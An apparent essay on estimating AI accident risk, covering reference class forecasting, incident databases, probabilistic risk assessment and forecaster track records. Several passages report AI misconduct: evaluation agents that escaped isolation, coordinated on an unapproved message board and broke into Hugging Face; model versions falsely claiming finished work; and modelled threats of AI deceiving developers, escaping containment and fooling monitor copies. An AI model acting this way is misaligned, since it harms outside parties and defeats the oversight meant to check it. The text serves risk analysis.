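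Chance alone doesn't easily explain the difference. If each Thor launch had a 9% chance of failing, the probability of five or more failures in ten launches would be about 1 in 1,000. The probability of finding such a bad first year is higher if someone searches through many rockets for one. A more likely explanation is that many of the 4,378 launches used rocket types that had already flown many times and lost their early faults.

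New rockets therefore seem a more suitable comparison, but they differ from one another too. Benjamin and colleagues fitted curves to four launch vehicles, with starting failure probabilities of 13%, 36%, 43% and 72%. The lowest, for the Shuttle, was estimated in hindsight.

### John Smith's chances

In 1876 the logician John Venn asked how likely John Smith, an Englishman of fifty with tuberculosis, was to live to sixty-one. Smith belongs to many classes, including Englishmen aged fifty and people with tuberculosis, and each has its own survival rate. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named this the problem of the reference class and advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics.

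This advice works when one class lies inside another, but often two classes only overlap. Suppose that 70% of Englishmen aged fifty live another eleven years, that 20% of people with tuberculosis do, and that nobody has records for people in both groups. Neither class is narrower than the other, and the two rates don't determine the rate for people like Smith, who belong to both. That rate could be below 20% if the disease is deadlier at fifty than at thirty.

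The problem looks like a difficulty only for people who define probability as a frequency. Alan Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that it affects the other main interpretations as well:

- The classical interpretation counts equally possible outcomes, so the answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities.
- The logical interpretation measures how strongly evidence supports a conclusion, so it depends on how someone describes the evidence.
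- The propensity interpretation treats probability as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, and somebody has to say which facts about Smith belong to the set-up.
- The subjectivist interpretation treats probability as a person's degree of belief. If any consistent beliefs are allowed, the problem disappears, but so does any reason to prefer 20% to 70%. If beliefs have to match known frequencies, the person must choose which frequencies to match.

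Hájek argues that every probability is conditional. Smith's chance is 70% given that he is an Englishman of fifty and 20% given that he has tuberculosis, and the two statements don't conflict. Hájek concedes that this doesn't solve the practical problem, because an insurer still has to choose one of the two probabilities to set a premium. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that treating probabilities as degrees of belief doesn't settle which facts should constrain them.

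### Forecasting from similar projects

In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people underestimate costs and delays because they think through the steps of their own project and neglect how similar projects turned out. Forecasting this way is called taking the inside view. The outside view starts from the statistics of similar cases and largely ignores the details of the new one.

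Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster collects similar completed projects, works out how far each exceeded its estimate, and raises the new estimate by enough to cover the overruns in a chosen share of them. Oxford Global Projects (2020) did this for the British transport ministry in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*. Half of the 355 rail projects in its data cost at most 19% more than the basic estimate, and 80% cost at most 60% more. A planner who estimates £100 million for a rail project and accepts a one-in-five chance of overspending would therefore budget £160 million.

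Consultants first used the method in 2004, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters expected to spend £320 million, including a reserve for surprises. From the reference class, the consultants estimated an 80% chance that the cost would stay within £400 million. By the time a line opened in 2014, the plans had changed, and it cost £628 million in 2004 prices. One overrun doesn't prove an 80% forecast wrong, and the consultants had warned that their figures were probably too low for such an early stage.

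Tests on many projects are more informative. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, found that reference class forecasting predicted both cost and time more accurately than two common ways of forecasting from a project's own plan and progress. According to Oxford Global Projects, the study covered 56 construction projects, and the most accurate cost forecasts came from the narrowest class, projects by the same company. In another study, researchers used three quarters of 420 Turkish building projects as a reference class to predict the costs of the rest. These predictions were more accurate than the usual estimates, although other statistical methods did better once the designs were complete.

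Oxford Global Projects maintains Flyvbjerg's data, so it has a stake in the method, but its review also includes less favourable results. A study of 65 chemical projects found the method suitable only for large, similar projects. In Saudi Arabia, a model based on the causes of past overruns was more accurate than the method. Park argues in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* that the method was designed to correct honest mistakes, whereas public projects also face political pressure, and an official who wants a project approved can choose a class of past projects that makes it look safe.

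Most of this evidence concerns costs and delays, which can be measured for every completed project, so a class of 355 railways provides 355 measurements of cost overrun. Catastrophic accidents might not occur in a class of 355 AI systems, and by the rule of three, this would show only that fewer than about 1% of such systems have one.

### One hospital, many base rates

Suppose a British hospital is about to give an AI agent access to its records system and wants to know how likely the agent is to fail. The hospital could compare the agent with earlier versions of the model, other large software projects or other new technologies that can kill people.

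| Reference class | What counts as failure | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Previous version of a GPT-5 model | Claiming to have finished work it hadn't | 0.26% of replies |
| 5,303 IT projects | Costing more than estimated | About 40% of projects |
| 211 IT projects | Delivering at least 85% less benefit than forecast | About 20% of projects |
| Rocket launches, 1957–1999 | Launch failure | 9% of launches |
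| Nuclear reactors | Core melt | 0.02% per reactor-year |

The first row comes from OpenAI's study of real conversations, the IT figures from Oxford Global Projects, and the last two from Benjamin and colleagues. The highest percentage is about 2,000 times the lowest, but much of this difference comes from what people counted. If the agent writes 1,000 replies a day, a rate of 0.26% per reply means two or three false claims a day. The 40% chance of going over budget applies once, to the whole project.

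The hospital can make the comparison fairer by asking a single question, such as whether the agent will cause a serious accident in its first year. This rules out the IT projects, whose records cover costs, delays and benefits but not accidents. If an earlier version had worked in 30 hospitals for a year each without such an accident, the 95% upper limit on the chance of one would be about 10% a year. The records of the new technologies imply a chance of 0.02% if a year in a hospital is like a year of running a reactor, 9% if it is like an average rocket launch, and 50% if it is like a launch in Thor's first year. These estimates differ by a factor of 2,500, and nothing in the records shows which comparison is right.

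Even within one type of project, choosing a narrower class of past cases can change the forecast. Worldwide, the average IT project cost 42% more than estimated, but the average overrun for 171 British projects was 9%. However, the typical British project took 51% longer than planned, based on 36 cases, while the typical project worldwide finished on schedule. A hospital that chose the British class would therefore expect a smaller cost overrun but a longer delay.

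The averages also don't show how badly a small group of projects overran. The typical IT project worldwide kept to its budget, and 80% overran by no more than 50%. For the average overrun to reach 42%, projects between the 80th and 95th percentiles must have overrun by at least 150% on average. Oxford Global Projects left out the top and bottom 5%, so that average excludes the worst cases. A hospital that planned for a typical project would overlook most of its financial risk.

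### What makes one class better than another?

A good reference class contains cases that fail for the same reasons as the new one. The philosopher James Franklin suggests counting a feature as relevant if the outcome varies with it. A house's price, for example, varies with the number of bathrooms but not with the owner's eye colour. In project management, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021), in *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, used interviews to identify six properties of similar projects, then tested the method on 52 real projects.

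By this test, the previous version of a model seems to be the best comparison for everyday errors, because the two versions share much of their training and many of their users. But it can be a poor comparison for particular errors, such as misstated tool results, which became about three times as common with GPT-5.4. Rockets share almost no causes of failure with language models, but they may still help answer broader questions, such as how often designers of a new technology overlook something important, since the actual risk of new systems has often been several times the calculated risk.

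The class also has to be large enough. If a class of n cases has a base rate p, the expected squared error of using it for a new case's probability is roughly

(p − p_new)² + p(1 − p)/n,

where p_new is the new case's true probability. The first term is the error from using cases that are too different, and the second is the error from having too few. Oxford Global Projects considers fewer than 20 projects too small a class. With 20 projects and a base rate of 40%, the second term corresponds to an error of about 11 percentage points. With 5,303 projects it is below one point, so the 20 close matches are better only if the large class is wrong by more than about 11 points. For an accident with a probability of 1 in 1,000, 20 cases are almost useless, however similar they are.

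Statistical tests can suggest whether to merge two classes, but they can easily miss a real difference when one class is small. The six British bridges and tunnels in the data overran by 60% on average, compared with 28% for the full international class. The difference was not statistically significant, so Oxford Global Projects recommended the international figure. That may be the best available choice, but six projects are too few to show that British overruns are similar to those elsewhere.

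It is better to choose a class of past cases by checking which one predicts new cases most accurately. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem of choosing a class for someone who makes many predictions at once, although they can't solve it for an individual case. A hospital with thousands of checked summaries can test whether the previous version's error rate predicts the new version's better than the error rate for letters from the same department does. It can't run the same test on forecasts of whether the agent will wipe the records, because it would have at most one outcome to check.

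A forecaster who can't choose between classes can average them. One way is to treat the broad class's base rate q as if it were worth m observations and add the narrow class's k failures in n trials:

estimate = (m · q + k) / (m + n).

For the new rocket, q is 0.09, k is 5 and n is 10. The estimate is 43% if m is 2, about 29% if m is 10, and 13% if m is 100. The value of m should be smaller the more rockets differ, because the rate for rockets in general is then a poorer guide to any one of them. The four fitted curves range from 13% to 72%, which suggests a small m. With only a few classes to compare, m is partly a guess, which is why some philosophers prefer to give a range instead of a single probability.

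### The argument over "outside view"

In discussions of AI, people often use the term "outside view" for much weaker reasoning than reference class forecasting. *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021) lists things the author had heard people call outside views, including extending a trend, deferring to expert surveys and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. His lists of outside views and inside views both include the same model of when advanced AI will arrive. He guesses that only about 20% of uses of the term involve a reference class.

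Kokotajlo mainly objects that people trust these other methods because reference class forecasting has a good reputation. Evidence that past overruns help predict the cost of a railway doesn't support using a feeling of implausibility to predict AI. He also objects to the claim that, because nobody has ever seen a rapid rise to superhuman AI, forecasters must take the outside view of it. He thinks this is backwards, since a reference class would be much more useful if there had been many such events. He recommends dropping the term "outside view" and naming the method instead, such as "analogy" for a comparison with few cases or weak similarities.

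One reader agreed that "the outside view" covers different things but thought banning the term went too far, because people misuse plenty of useful words. Another saw a real distinction between looking for patterns in past cases and reasoning about how something works. Both replies seem reasonable, but neither makes a weak analogy stronger. When someone says "the outside view" gives a 1% chance of disaster, it is fair to ask which cases they counted and why those cases resemble this one.

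There is still a good case for using base rates. Oxford Global Projects cites a study of 399 political forecasters in which those trained in reasoning about probability made more accurate forecasts, and using comparison classes and base rates contributed most to the improvement. Analogies can also help if people use them systematically. *Relative performance of judgmental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects* found that 55 people with some expertise made better forecasts when they used a partly structured comparison to similar projects than when they used unaided judgement. They did better still when they pooled their analogies in groups.

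A forecaster who rejects every reference class will probably base the starting probability on intuition or a detailed story about the new system. For the Shuttle, the record of older boosters was a much better guide than such judgement. So even a poor reference class can be a reasonable starting point, as long as the forecaster is ready to revise the estimate a lot.

### Why incident databases don't give a failure rate

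Collections of AI failures count reported failures but don't give base rates. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm, mostly from the news, that people submit and editors review. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents automatically in news articles. Calculating a failure rate from either would also require knowing how many times people used the systems and how many failures went unreported, and nobody knows these numbers.

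If λ is the failure rate per use, E the number of uses and r the share of failures that somebody reports, the expected number of reports is

N = λ · E · r.

Suppose a database contains 200 reports of dangerous medical advice from chatbots in one year. Chatbots might have given between one billion and ten billion pieces of medical advice that year, and between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 of the dangerous pieces might have led to a report. Even though the count of reports is exact, the failure rate could be anywhere from 1 in 500 to 1 in 500,000, a thousandfold range.

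Trends are just as hard to interpret. If reports double in a year while use quadruples, the failure rate has halved, provided people report the same share of failures. That share probably changes too, because journalists write more about AI when the public is interested and may stop covering a kind of failure once it is familiar.

Reporting also depends on the type of failure. If a lawyer cites court cases that a chatbot invented, the judge may describe it in a public ruling, but a nurse who notices and corrects a wrong dose in a summary usually leaves nothing for a journalist to find. The mix of failures in a database is therefore a poor guide to the mix in use. Database editors also have to decide whether to count a thousand fake videos from one scam as one incident or a thousand.

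The databases are more useful for finding out what can go wrong. A hospital listing the ways its agent could cause harm can search them for failures it hasn't thought of, and even one well-documented case shows that a failure is possible. Calculating failure rates from the counts would require developers to publish how much people use their systems for each kind of task, as Waymo publishes the miles its cars drive. It would also require a reporting rule like the one for driverless car crashes, so that the counts don't depend on which failures reach the news.

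## Can the probability of an AI accident be calculated from its steps?

Neither testing nor past cases could tell the hospital how likely its AI agent is to destroy the patient records. The hospital could instead try probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), as engineers do for reactor accidents, and combine the probabilities of the steps. Suppose the agent issues a command to delete the records once in ten years, the permission system fails to block such a command one time in 50, and the backup turns out to be unusable one time in 100. The frequency of losing the records is then

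1/10 × 1/50 × 1/100 = 1/50,000 per year.

The hospital can measure the last figure by regularly restoring its backups and counting the failures. The first is much harder to measure because the agent is new. Multiplying the figures is also wrong if the agent can reach the backup, since whatever leads it to delete the records may lead it to delete the backup too. If it always deletes both, the frequency is 1 in 500 per year. Several groups have recently tried this kind of calculation for much larger AI accidents, and they face the same two difficulties.

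### Likelihood levels instead of exact probabilities

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that engineers can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers with known failure rates, but nobody can usefully divide a modern AI model this way. The steps in their version of PRA are therefore mostly events in the world, not failures of parts. For deliberate misuse, an assessor might calculate

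P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone misuses it).

The assessor works through a checklist of the system's abilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, the assessor writes scenarios that end in harm. Some involve mistakes, and others involve things the system does well, such as devising an effective new scam.

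Assessors give each scenario a likelihood level instead of an exact probability. Level 8 runs from 1 in 10 to certainty, and each level below it covers probabilities ten times smaller, down to level 1, which runs from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million. Level 0 is for events with a probability below 1 in a trillion, such as someone building a perpetual motion machine. No level covers probabilities between 1 in a trillion and 1 in 100 million, but this gap hardly matters yet, because nobody has evidence that could distinguish a 1 in a billion chance of an AI accident from a 1 in 100 million chance.

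There are also six severity levels, from at least one death or $10 million in damage up to at least 500 million deaths. A table converts each combination of likelihood and severity into a risk rating from 0 to 9, and a spreadsheet shows the highest rating in each category. If team members still disagree after comparing their reasons, they use the highest well-supported estimate.

Wisakanto and colleagues chose the highest figures to avoid underestimating the risk, but reporting only the highest rating can still underestimate it. If an assessor finds 50 separate scenarios of equal severity, each with a 1 in 500 chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 10%, but the headline rating would be the same as for one such scenario. The spreadsheet lists how many scenarios fall at each level, so a careful reader could notice the problem.

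The spreadsheet was an alpha version in initial user testing when Wisakanto and colleagues described it. They accept that two teams may not reach exactly the same ratings, and that estimates for events that have never happened are hard to confirm.

### Estimating the damage from cyber attacks

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has built more detailed models of a narrower problem. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, cover nine kinds of cyber attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. For each kind they estimate

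annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt ten ransomware attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The annual damage is $10 million. If AI increases each of the four factors by 50%, the damage rises to about $51 million, because 1.5⁴ is about 5.1.

To estimate an attack's chance of success, Murray and colleagues divide it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and assume that every step has to succeed. They use past attacks to estimate the damage without AI, then ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve hacking problems of a given difficulty. The problems come from two benchmarks with 40 tasks each. Nine security experts gave estimates for one kind of attack, before and after a discussion.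 To cover all nine kinds of attack, the researchers also had language models play the part of experts.

Because the experts give ranges, the researchers combine their answers by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input from its range, calculates the damage and repeats the process many times, producing a spread of possible outcomes instead of a single figure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains the general procedure.

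AI systems available at the time increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios. A hypothetical system that could solve every benchmark task increased it further. No single factor explained the increase across all the scenarios. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable systems, which usually worry people most.

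The language models often predicted a smaller increase than the human experts did, and with more confidence. Models trained on similar text may simply repeat the same opinion, so their confidence doesn't show that they had better information.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They also assume an unfavourable case, in which attackers can use all of an AI system's dangerous abilities, either by getting around its safeguards or by modifying a freely available model. But neither benchmark tests how well a model can trick people, which is the main step in a phishing attack.

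### Six uncertain steps

Suppose an accident needs six things to happen, and experts put the probability of each between 10% and 50%. Multiplying the six probabilities gives a one-in-a-million chance of an accident if each is 10%, and a 1.6% chance if each is 50%. A fivefold uncertainty about each step therefore becomes a more than 15,000-fold uncertainty about the accident.

The extremes of the range, one in a million and 1.6%, are unlikely if the errors in the six estimates are unrelated, because high values for some steps offset low values for others. When a computer picks each probability separately from its range, on a logarithmic scale, a typical result is 1 in 8,000, and 90% of results fall between about 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 1,200. But one group of experts may be too optimistic about AI security in general, which would make all six estimates too low. Almost the whole range would then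 be possible.

In a preprint from June 2026, analysts calculated a 12.8% chance that people will lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. They listed six threats, such as an AI system that deceives its developers, and gave each a starting probability of 10% to 20%. They multiplied that by the chances of each of two or three safeguards failing. For deception, the calculation is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45, or 2.7%. Adding up the six threats gives about 12%.

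The interval is narrow for a question on which experts disagree so widely. The simulation drew each input independently, so most of the errors cancelled out. When the analysts moved all six starting probabilities to the low or high ends of their ranges, the result changed much more. The last row of the table shows the result when the safeguards' failure probabilities move with them.

| What varies | Chance of losing control by 2070 |
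|---|---|
| Every input separately (90% of results) | 11.3% to 14.4% |
| Six starting probabilities, all low or all high | 8.2% to 17.9% |
| Every input, all low or all high | 4% to 30% |

Even the last row uses the analysts' ranges, many of which they inferred from sources that give no such figure. For example, they put the chance that an AI system escapes containment at 60%, based partly on role-playing games in which a person playing the AI tried to talk a guard into releasing it. The agreement they note between their result and expert surveys isn't independent support, because they used those surveys to choose some of the inputs.

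Using likelihood levels doesn't avoid the problem either. If an assessor knows the probability of each of six steps only to within a factor of ten, the product is uncertain by up to a factor of a million, but the assessor still has to choose a level for the whole scenario.

### When the steps share a cause

Even exact probabilities for each step can give the wrong product. Suppose each of six steps in a cyber attack has a 20% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the whole attack has about a 1 in 16,000 chance. Now suppose that success depends mainly on whether the attacker's AI model is good enough. There is a 20% chance that it is, and each step then succeeds 80% of the time. Otherwise each step succeeds 5% of the time. The overall chance for each step is still 20%, but the chance that all six succeed is

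0.2 × 0.8⁶ + 0.8 × 0.05⁶ = 5.2%,

or about 800 times higher.

Analysts can represent this kind of dependence with a Bayesian network, a diagram that has arrows from each cause to the events it affects and gives the probability of each event for every combination of its causes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal to use such networks to judge whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a limit that should trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

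Bayesian networks need a lot of inputs. An event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024, probabilities. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep adapting to each other. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, say that most current models treat their inputs as independent, which they call "rarely justified". For instance, a language model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection.

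Copies of the same AI model are an even clearer example. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported that August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board.

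The number of agents that joined doesn't prove that they influenced one another, since 1,200 independent agents, each with a 58% chance of joining, would also produce about 700 attackers. The messages are better evidence because they show that the agents' runs weren't separate.

Suppose an analyst had given each of 1,200 agents a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking an outside company during an evaluation. If the agents acted independently, about one would attack on average, and more than ten attackers would be practically impossible. If they always acted together, the average would be the same, but 999 evaluations out of 1,000 would have no attackers and the other would have 1,200, which would probably overwhelm a company that had prepared for one or two.

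Dependence between failures also weakens safeguards. If a developer uses one copy of a model to monitor another, a misleading document that fools the first copy may well fool the second. Multiplying their failure probabilities, as engineers do for two backup pumps, can therefore underestimate the chance that both fail.

### Accidents that nobody listed

A probabilistic risk assessment leaves out accidents that nobody thought of, such as the candle fire at Browns Ferry. Reactor analysts at least understood how water, valves and cables behave, but Wisakanto and colleagues compare an AI system to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. AI agents can also reach a goal by routes their developers never considered.

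Experts at the workshop suggested that many current models may effectively give lower bounds on the risk, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. This is true only if the estimates for the listed scenarios are not too high. The analysts who modelled loss of control, for example, added the probabilities of their six threats as if no two could happen at once, which makes the total slightly too high. A total that leaves out some scenarios and overestimates others could be too high or too low.

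Even a genuine lower bound would be of little use to a regulator who wants to know that a risk is acceptably small, because it can only show that the risk is too large. If the calculated risk is 1 in 10,000 and the limit is 1 in 1,000, scenarios missing from the calculation could still take the total over the limit.

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that nuclear power, aviation, cyber security, finance and submarines all combine calculated probabilities with firm requirements meant to rule out unacceptable events. They think AI needs both, but that firm guarantees are hard to provide when developers can't fully explain how their models work.

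Firm requirements are easier to set for the systems around a model. The hospital could keep a backup on a disk that the agent can't reach. This would protect the records against every way the agent might delete them, including ways nobody listed. It wouldn't protect them from an agent that quietly changed a few doses every week, because the hospital would copy the errors into each new backup.

### Inputs that nobody has measured well

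The most important inputs are often the hardest to measure. To estimate the chance that an AI system helps someone make a biological weapon, analysts need to know its uplift, which is how much it improves a person's chances of success in the laboratory. In a randomised trial with 153 people, help from a language model made participants an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the help may have reduced their chances or more than doubled them.

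This uncertainty grows quickly when a calculation has several laboratory steps. Suppose someone must complete five tasks and, without AI, has a 25% chance of succeeding at each, or about 1 in 1,000 overall. With an uplift of 1.4 at every task, the overall chance is about 1 in 190. At the two ends of the uplift's interval, it is 1 in 4,600 and 1 in 8. The errors don't cancel out, because the analyst uses the same uncertain uplift five times.

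A larger trial would narrow the interval. But the participants used models from mid-2025, and a trial takes months to plan and run, so newer models will probably be available by the time the results appear.

Analysts can instead use benchmark scores, which are cheap to produce and up to date, but a benchmark doesn't measure how often people will misuse an ability or how much harm they will do. Touzet and colleagues describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not outputs. Experts have to estimate the rest, and the workshop participants noted that few people know enough about both AI and, for example, biological weapons. Jackson and colleagues also expect that as more attackers use AI for ordinary tasks, it will become difficult to find out how successful they would have been without it.

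### Can a model rank risks if its total is wrong?

People who build these models generally don't claim that the totals are accurate. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing specific numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree. If one expert thinks AI will double the number of attackers and another thinks the number will hardly change, they can look for evidence on that question instead of arguing about whether the overall risk is "serious". This argument seems right even if the total is inaccurate.

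Jackson and colleagues add that two models may give very different totals but still agree on which safeguard helps most. This holds within a single chain of steps. When the damage is a product of four factors, halving any one factor halves the damage, whatever the other three are. A measure that halves attackers' success rate therefore reduces damage more than one that cuts their attempts by 10%, whether the annual damage is $1 million or $1 billion.

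Rankings are much less reliable when they compare different kinds of accident. A government choosing between halving the damage from phishing and halving the damage from attacks on power stations needs to know the total damage from each to tell which is larger.

A ranking of safeguards can also depend on how the analysts drew the diagram. In the loss-of-control preprint, better techniques for keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions reduced the risk by 10.5%, while better control over who can use the systems reduced it by about 4%. But the analysts had counted alignment techniques as a safeguard against three of the six threats, and access control against only one. If they had counted access control against two more threats, the order might have been different.

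The usual way to test a risk model is to compare its predictions with what happened, as actuaries do with flood records. Jackson and colleagues say that AI risk models haven't been validated this way, because the catastrophes they model haven't happened and near misses are poorly documented. Expert review of the inputs, which SaferAI used, can catch implausible values but can't show that the results are right.

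Analysts could test some of SaferAI's models, since phishing and ransomware attacks happen every day. Testing them would be difficult, because estimates of the damage vary a lot between sources and records often don't show whether the attackers used AI. Even if those models proved accurate, that would be little evidence that analysts can accurately model sabotage of a power station, which is much rarer.

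For everything else, Jackson and colleagues suggest partial checks. Analysts can vary each input to see which ones change the answer most, or test one part of a model separately. They can also build several models with different structures, as weather forecasters do. If the models agree, we should be more confident in the result, but only slightly if they all use the same experts and benchmarks. AI risk analysts also rarely get to learn which models to trust by comparing predictions with outcomes, as weather forecasters can the next day.

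Jackson and colleagues also found no agreement on which kind of diagram suits which risk, how many scenarios are enough, or whether skilled forecasters or language models can replace scarce specialists. They also ask who should build the risk models, who should check them and how much developers should have to disclose. Some of the answers depend on how people will use the result. A regulator who sets a limit needs a cautious upper estimate, while a company deciding which weakness to fix first may only need a rough comparison.

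### What regulators ask for and what developers publish

Regulators have asked developers to assess AI risks before the methods for doing so are established. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI are expected to estimate and model the systemic risks of their most advanced models. They are expected to use "state of the art" methods, which the code does not define, as Jackson and colleagues point out. California requires the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The definition does not specify how likely that harm has to be.

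Many researchers and some developers are now working on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In its safety case, the hospital might argue that the agent's account can't delete records, that staff would notice an attempt to get around this restriction, and that a separate backup works. A safety case can combine measurements with engineering arguments and doesn't have to end in a probability.

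A safety case still depends on its weakest claims. If an argument needs ten independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. If one is false, the argument no longer shows that the system is safe, though an accident won't necessarily follow. The reasoning that connects the claims could also be wrong. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that a safety case may also define the system's use too narrowly, and so leave out the situations in which the system is most dangerous. Touzet and colleagues want risk models to be used as evidence for safety cases, not as an alternative to them. This seems sensible, because someone who has to list the ways a system could cause harm is less likely to overlook one than someone who only has to argue that it is safe.

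Developers mostly report risk in words. In the system cards they publish with new models, they may call a risk "low" or say that a model has not reached a certain capability threshold. Touzet and colleagues found in 2025 that public attempts to estimate risk were largely limited to measuring what models can do. No leading developer appears to have published a probability of serious harm with its safeguards in place.

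The inputs are so uncertain that an exact figure would probably be misleading. But a word like "low" could mean 1 in 100 to one reader and 1 in 100,000 to another, and a regulator might accept the second and reject the first. A developer could at least state which likelihood level it means and over what period, and list the assumptions that would move the risk to the next level.

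## How accurate have forecasts about AI been?

Risk models for AI depend heavily on expert judgement, so the track record of experts and other forecasters matters. Most AI forecasts that have been checked concern test scores and revenue. Forecasters usually underestimated progress, although some scenario writers and executives overestimated it. There seem to be very few scored forecasts of AI failures.

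### Scoring a probability

In 1950 Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, proposed a way to score probability forecasts. Write f for the stated probability, and let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score over N forecasts is the average squared difference:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (f − o)².

Lower is better. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

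Suppose three people forecast rain for the same ten days, and it rains on five of them.

| Forecaster | Five days | Other five days | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Ben | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Cleo | 100% | 0% | 0.20 |
| *Days with rain* | *4 of 5* | *1 of 5* | |

A calibration curve groups forecasts by stated probability and plots how often the event happened in each group. Ana's points lie exactly on the diagonal, because it rained on 80% of her 80% days and 20% of her 20% days. Cleo's don't, because it rained on only 80% of the days when she was certain of rain. Ben is as well calibrated as Ana, but his forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. His Brier score is worse than hers because it also measures how well forecasts distinguish wet days from dry ones.

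Calibration is much harder to check at low probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 events a 1% chance each, but the true chance is 3%. The probability that at most one of them happens is

0.97¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.03 × 0.97⁹⁹ = 0.19.

A forecaster who is wrong by a factor of three will look well calibrated about a fifth of the time. It takes about 500 events to distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance fairly reliably, and about 50,000 to distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 3 in 10,000.

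The Brier score also barely separates good from bad forecasts of rare events. If the true chance is 3%, forecasting 1% worsens the expected score by only 0.02², or 0.0004. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, forecasting 1 in a million worsens it by about a millionth. Some researchers prefer a logarithmic score, in which the penalty is −ln of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. The penalty is 13.8 for a forecast of 1 in a million and 6.9 for a forecast of 1 in 1,000, but only if the event happens.

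### Why weather forecasters are well calibrated

American weather forecasters have published probabilities of rain since the 1960s, and these forecasts are known to be well calibrated. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on 60 days a year has 300 outcomes after five years. If the forecasts are well calibrated, rain will usually have fallen on 20 to 40 of those days. The forecaster also learns the next day whether it rained, and will soon see a similar weather pattern again.

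People who forecast AI may wait years to learn whether they were right, and by then the systems have changed. The outcomes they forecast also tend to share causes, so if AI progress speeds up unexpectedly, a forecaster can be wrong about ten benchmarks at once, which is closer to one mistake than to ten. Weather forecasters have the same problem with rare events, since a good record of predicting tomorrow's rain is weak evidence that they can estimate the chance of a once-in-500-years flood.

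### A tournament that started in 2022

The largest test of forecasts about catastrophic risks is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In 2022, its 169 participants answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They were either experts in a relevant field or superforecasters, people with the best records in earlier forecasting competitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that have since been resolved.

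Four of them were about AI benchmarks. The table shows the average probability that each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

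If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance that all four would happen. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. If fast enough progress would produce all four together, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 2% chance of that, and the experts' about 9%. The outcomes still count against both groups, but much less than four separate surprises would.

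The same people who underestimated progress in AI were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

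Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple methods: assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat extending the trend. The simple methods had an advantage because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen.

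The organisers also found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term existential risks. This may partly be because 38 questions are too few to identify the best forecasters. For now, experts' track records are little help in choosing between their estimates of a catastrophe by 2100.

### Forecasts one year ahead

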